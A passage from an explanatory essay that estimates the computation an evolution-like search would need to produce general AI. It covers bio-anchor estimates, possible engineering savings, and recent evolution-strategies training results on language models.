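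*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes much further and proposes simulating molecules. Ahuja and Schmidt report that it starts with 10¹⁰ people of 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplies by a million to include all other life, and assumes one operation per atom per second, for a total of 10⁶⁰ FLOP. They think one operation per atom per second is far too few, but also that the factor of a million is arbitrary and that many of the atoms had nothing to do with intelligence.

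Ege Erdil based another estimate on energy. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so the energy the Earth receives from the Sun limits how much computation could have happened here. After rough allowances for waste, Erdil estimated 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt redid the calculation with the efficiency of a human brain and got 6 × 10⁴⁰, slightly below Cotra's figure. However, simulating a natural process may take more energy than the process itself used, so neither figure is a firm limit on the computation a simulation would need.

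| Basis of the estimate | Total FLOP | Years of fivefold growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Insect neurons, printed lower figure | 3 × 10³⁸ | 17 |
| Worm brains (the evolution anchor) | 10⁴¹ | 20 |
| Insect neurons, corrected lower figure | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 21 |
| Energy from the Sun, Erdil's version | 10⁴⁵ | 26 |
| Insect neurons, upper figure | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 35 |
| Every molecule | 10⁶⁰ | 48 |

Fivefold growth almost certainly could not last that long. Today's AI chips perform very roughly 10¹² operations per joule, so performing 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP on them would use about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in 75,000 years. Companies could not close the gap by buying more chips, so either the chips or the search would have to become vastly more efficient.

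Observation selection effects could raise the requirement too, by up to six orders of magnitude in an estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt cite.

Cotra's overall forecast was that general AI would arrive in about the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says this date no longer seems plausible because progress has been so fast. The evolution anchor had little influence on the date, so the faster progress does not show that the anchor was wrong. But if general AI arrives soon, it will have needed far less computation than evolution used.

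### What an engineer could save

Researchers don't have to repeat evolution exactly. Shulman and Bostrom expected that a search would need less computation if it used graded tests and had help escaping local optima. They also expected reductions from avoiding evolution's inefficiencies, since evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal and doesn't use the fact that similar mutations often have similar effects. A language model that proposes changes can avoid some of this waste.

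Shorter tests might save more computation, since an engineer does not have to simulate an animal's whole life to find out how clever it is. Testing an insect-sized brain for one minute instead of a month would cut the computation by a factor of 43,000. The simulated environment could also take less computation. Shulman and Bostrom think an abstract environment that rewards reasoning could work better than a copy of nature, which also rewards fast reflexes and good eyesight. They rule out replacing simulation with robots in the real world, because evolution at real-world speed might take millions of years.

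Other savings are smaller than they seem. Skipping the evolution of cell chemistry adds little, because an estimate based on counting neurons already excludes the time before nervous systems existed. Avoiding local optima can save at most the time that evolution spent stuck in them. If it was stuck 99.9% of the time, that would save three orders of magnitude. To save ten, all the progress in a billion years of evolution would have to have taken only about a month.

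Searching fewer lineages could reduce the computation more. Most of the 10²⁵ neurons belonged to animals that were not our ancestors. If a search could follow a single lineage with at most 10¹⁸ neurons alive at once, the requirement would fall by seven orders of magnitude. With one-minute tests as well, it would fall from 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 1,400 times the largest published training run.

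That is close enough to be interesting, but both assumptions are guesses. Nobody knows which lineage will lead to intelligence, and the other species were part of the environment that shaped ours. A minute may be enough to test an insect's reflexes, but not a mind that has to learn for years before it can do anything impressive. Changing either assumption changes the answer by several orders of magnitude, which helps explain why Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the total savings would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

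Reducing the corrected lower figure by 5 orders of magnitude would still leave a search 6 billion times the size of the largest training run, and reducing it by 10 would leave one 60,000 times the size. With a reduction of 25 orders of magnitude, a laptop could evolve general AI overnight. Nobody has done this, so a reduction that large is believable only if the true starting requirement is much higher. Cotra allowed for a reduction of 5 orders of magnitude from better algorithms. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, she expected the requirement to halve every two or three years, so even that reduction would take 33 to 50 years.

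### What each test reveals

A more basic inefficiency is that selection gains very little information from each candidate. Shulman and Bostrom mention limits that the physicist David MacKay calculated for a simple model in which each part of the genome contributes to fitness independently. If half of each generation survives, an asexual population gains at most about one bit of information per generation, the answer to one yes-or-no question. At that rate, a billion generations would supply 125 megabytes. With sexual reproduction, the limit rises to roughly the square root of the genome's length, or about 10,000 bits per generation for a genome with 100 million sites.

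Gradient descent gets far more information from each test than evolutionary search does. Backpropagation takes about as much computation as running a neural network two more times, however many weights it has. For a network with a billion weights, one test shows which way to adjust each one.

Evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary methods, can estimate the same instructions from scores alone. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, describe the version that researchers now use on language models. The program makes N copies of a network and adds a different set of random numbers, v, to the weights of each. It scores the copies and then calculates:

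g = (1/Nσ) × [v₁f(μ + σv₁) + … + v_N f(μ + σv_N)]

Here μ is the list of current weights, σ sets the size of the random changes, and f is the score. Changes that came with high scores count for more in g, so g tends to point toward higher scores. The program moves the weights a small distance in the direction g and repeats the process.

Suppose a network has two weights, and its score rises by 3 for each unit added to the first and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second. With σ = 0.1, the program tries the four combinations of raising and lowering each weight:

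| Change to first weight | Change to second weight | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The formula then gives exactly 3 for the first weight and −1 for the second, although the program never measured either weight separately.

The estimate becomes very noisy when there are many weights, because each candidate supplies only one score and the formula credits it to every weight, including those whose changes did nothing useful. If the score changes roughly in proportion to changes in the weights, the noise is about √(d/N) times as large as the true gradient, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of candidates. With a billion weights, the program therefore needs about a billion candidates to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient. It can use fewer candidates if it takes smaller steps,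 so that the errors average out over time, but then it needs more steps.

The number of candidates needed depends on the number of effective dimensions, meaning the independent directions of change that affect the score. Noise in the other directions is harmless. If only 1,000 directions affect the score in a network with a billion weights, about 1,000 candidates are enough.

### Local minima in large networks

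Gradient descent also follows the local slope, so it could get stuck in a local optimum, called a local minimum when the aim is to reduce error. In large networks, poor local minima seldom stop it. Sarkar and colleagues cite theoretical work on very wide networks, whose output changes almost in proportion to small changes in the weights. For standard measures of error, this makes the landscape near the starting point bowl-shaped, so gradient descent reaches the global minimum. Real networks only partly fit this theory, and reaching the lowest error on the training examples does not guarantee general intelligence.

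The advantage comes from the landscape, so evolution strategies also have it when they train the same network on the same score. Let d be the number of weights in the network and σ the size of the random changes made to them. Sarkar and colleagues proved that as the network grows, the evolution strategies update approaches the ordinary gradient, provided σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, which is about 0.00003 for a billion weights. With larger random changes, the updates can grow without limit, even on some smooth problems.

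In that limit, an evolution strategy becomes a computationally intensive form of gradient descent. It should avoid poor local minima about as well as gradient descent does, but it loses any special ability to jump across valleys. Its main problem is then how much computation each step takes.

Searches over programs or network layouts may have no smooth slope to follow, so fitness valleys can still stop them.

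### Training with thirty candidates

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried evolution strategies on language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using only 30 candidates per step. Until recently, language models seemed to have too many weights for this method. A theoretical analysis they cite found that the computation needed to search over weights grows with the square of their number.

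Their main task was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared evolution strategies with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, and gave every method the same number of training evaluations. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the seven models:

| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
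|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

In most cases, evolution strategies matched the final reinforcement learning result with less than a fifth of the evaluations. They also did not need to be tuned for each model, whereas Qiu and colleagues searched for good settings for every reinforcement learning run.

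If all 7 billion weights of the larger Qwen model mattered independently, the noise in a gradient estimate from 30 candidates would be about 15,000 times as long as the gradient itself. Because the method worked, probably far fewer directions matter. Qiu and colleagues suggest this may be because fine-tuning a language model involves few effective dimensions, as earlier work found. They also propose that random changes to the weights smooth out a jagged score, but say they have no direct evidence yet.

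The results don't show that evolution strategies are generally more efficient than gradient descent. When a model gets a score only for its final answer, reinforcement learning also has to estimate the gradient from noisy trials, so backpropagation loses much of its advantage. Ordinary language-model training has a correct next word at every position, so it can calculate the gradient for those examples directly.

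Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL, a method that makes each evolutionary step take much less computation. Changing every number in a 4,096 × 4,096 grid of weights normally requires nearly 17 million random numbers per candidate. EGGROLL needs only 8,192, because it generates two random lists of 4,096 numbers and multiplies each number in one by each number in the other to get the changes. This made training about a hundred times faster for billion-weight models when the populations were large.

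They used it to fine-tune a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics. After 12 hours on 32 graphics processors, its score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 7% to 33%. On a harder competition it rose only from 11% to 13%.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that the shortcut increases the noise by only 0.098% for grids 4,096 wide, under a simplifying assumption. EGGROLL tests each random change and its opposite, and they replaced this pair with a single test. With equal running time, this significantly improved results in 11 of 14 fine-tuning experiments and did not significantly worsen them in the other three. These savings reduce the computation per candidate, but the number of candidates needed still depends on how many directions matter.

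### Starting from nothing

Fine-tuning begins with a model that can already read the question, write arithmetic and sometimes get the answer right, so small changes to its weights produce different scores that the search can use. A network with random weights would fail every Countdown problem, and so would nearly all its altered copies. The search would then be stuck on the same kind of plateau as in the example of giving bacteria IQ tests.

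A more gradual score can avoid the plateau. Sarkar and colleagues used evolutionary search to train a small language model from scratch, scoring candidates on how well they predicted the next character of text. The method needed a very large population, and a population of two did much worse. With 1,048,576 candidates per step, the model reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a network of similar dimensions they trained with plain gradient descent. Both networks processed the same amount of text per step, but the evolutionary run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

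This is good evidence that evolution strategies can train a language model from random weights, and a factor of 180 is small beside the 15 orders of magnitude for natural evolution. However, the network was tiny, with six layers and a width of 256, and the two designs differed, so the factor of 180 does not isolate the effect of the training method. Gradient descent's advantage in compute would probably grow with the number of effective dimensions, but nobody has measured it for a large model trained from scratch.

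When a network starts from scratch, people also choose the text and the score. The text contains human knowledge, and predicting it gives the network a useful score from the first step. An evolutionary search that had to discover intelligence as nature did would have neither advantage.

### Evolving the training method

A search could also evolve the training method or network design and leave the weights to gradient descent. The total compute is then the number of candidates multiplied by the compute needed to test each one. If each test required a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, testing 1,000 candidates would take 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Compute growing fivefold a year would increase 1,000-fold in a little over four years. Testing 10¹³ candidates, roughly the number AutoML-Zero processed in a main run, would take 5 × 10³⁹ FLOP, which is not far below the evolution anchor.

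Language-model-guided searches such as AlphaEvolve typically need thousands of candidates, far fewer than random mutation would, so they take much less computation. Testing on small models reduces the computation further. A thousand tests at a thousandth of full size use as much as one full training run, though the gains may not carry over to large models. The calculation also assumes that one of the candidates would produce general AI after a single training run of today's size, and nobody knows whether that is true.
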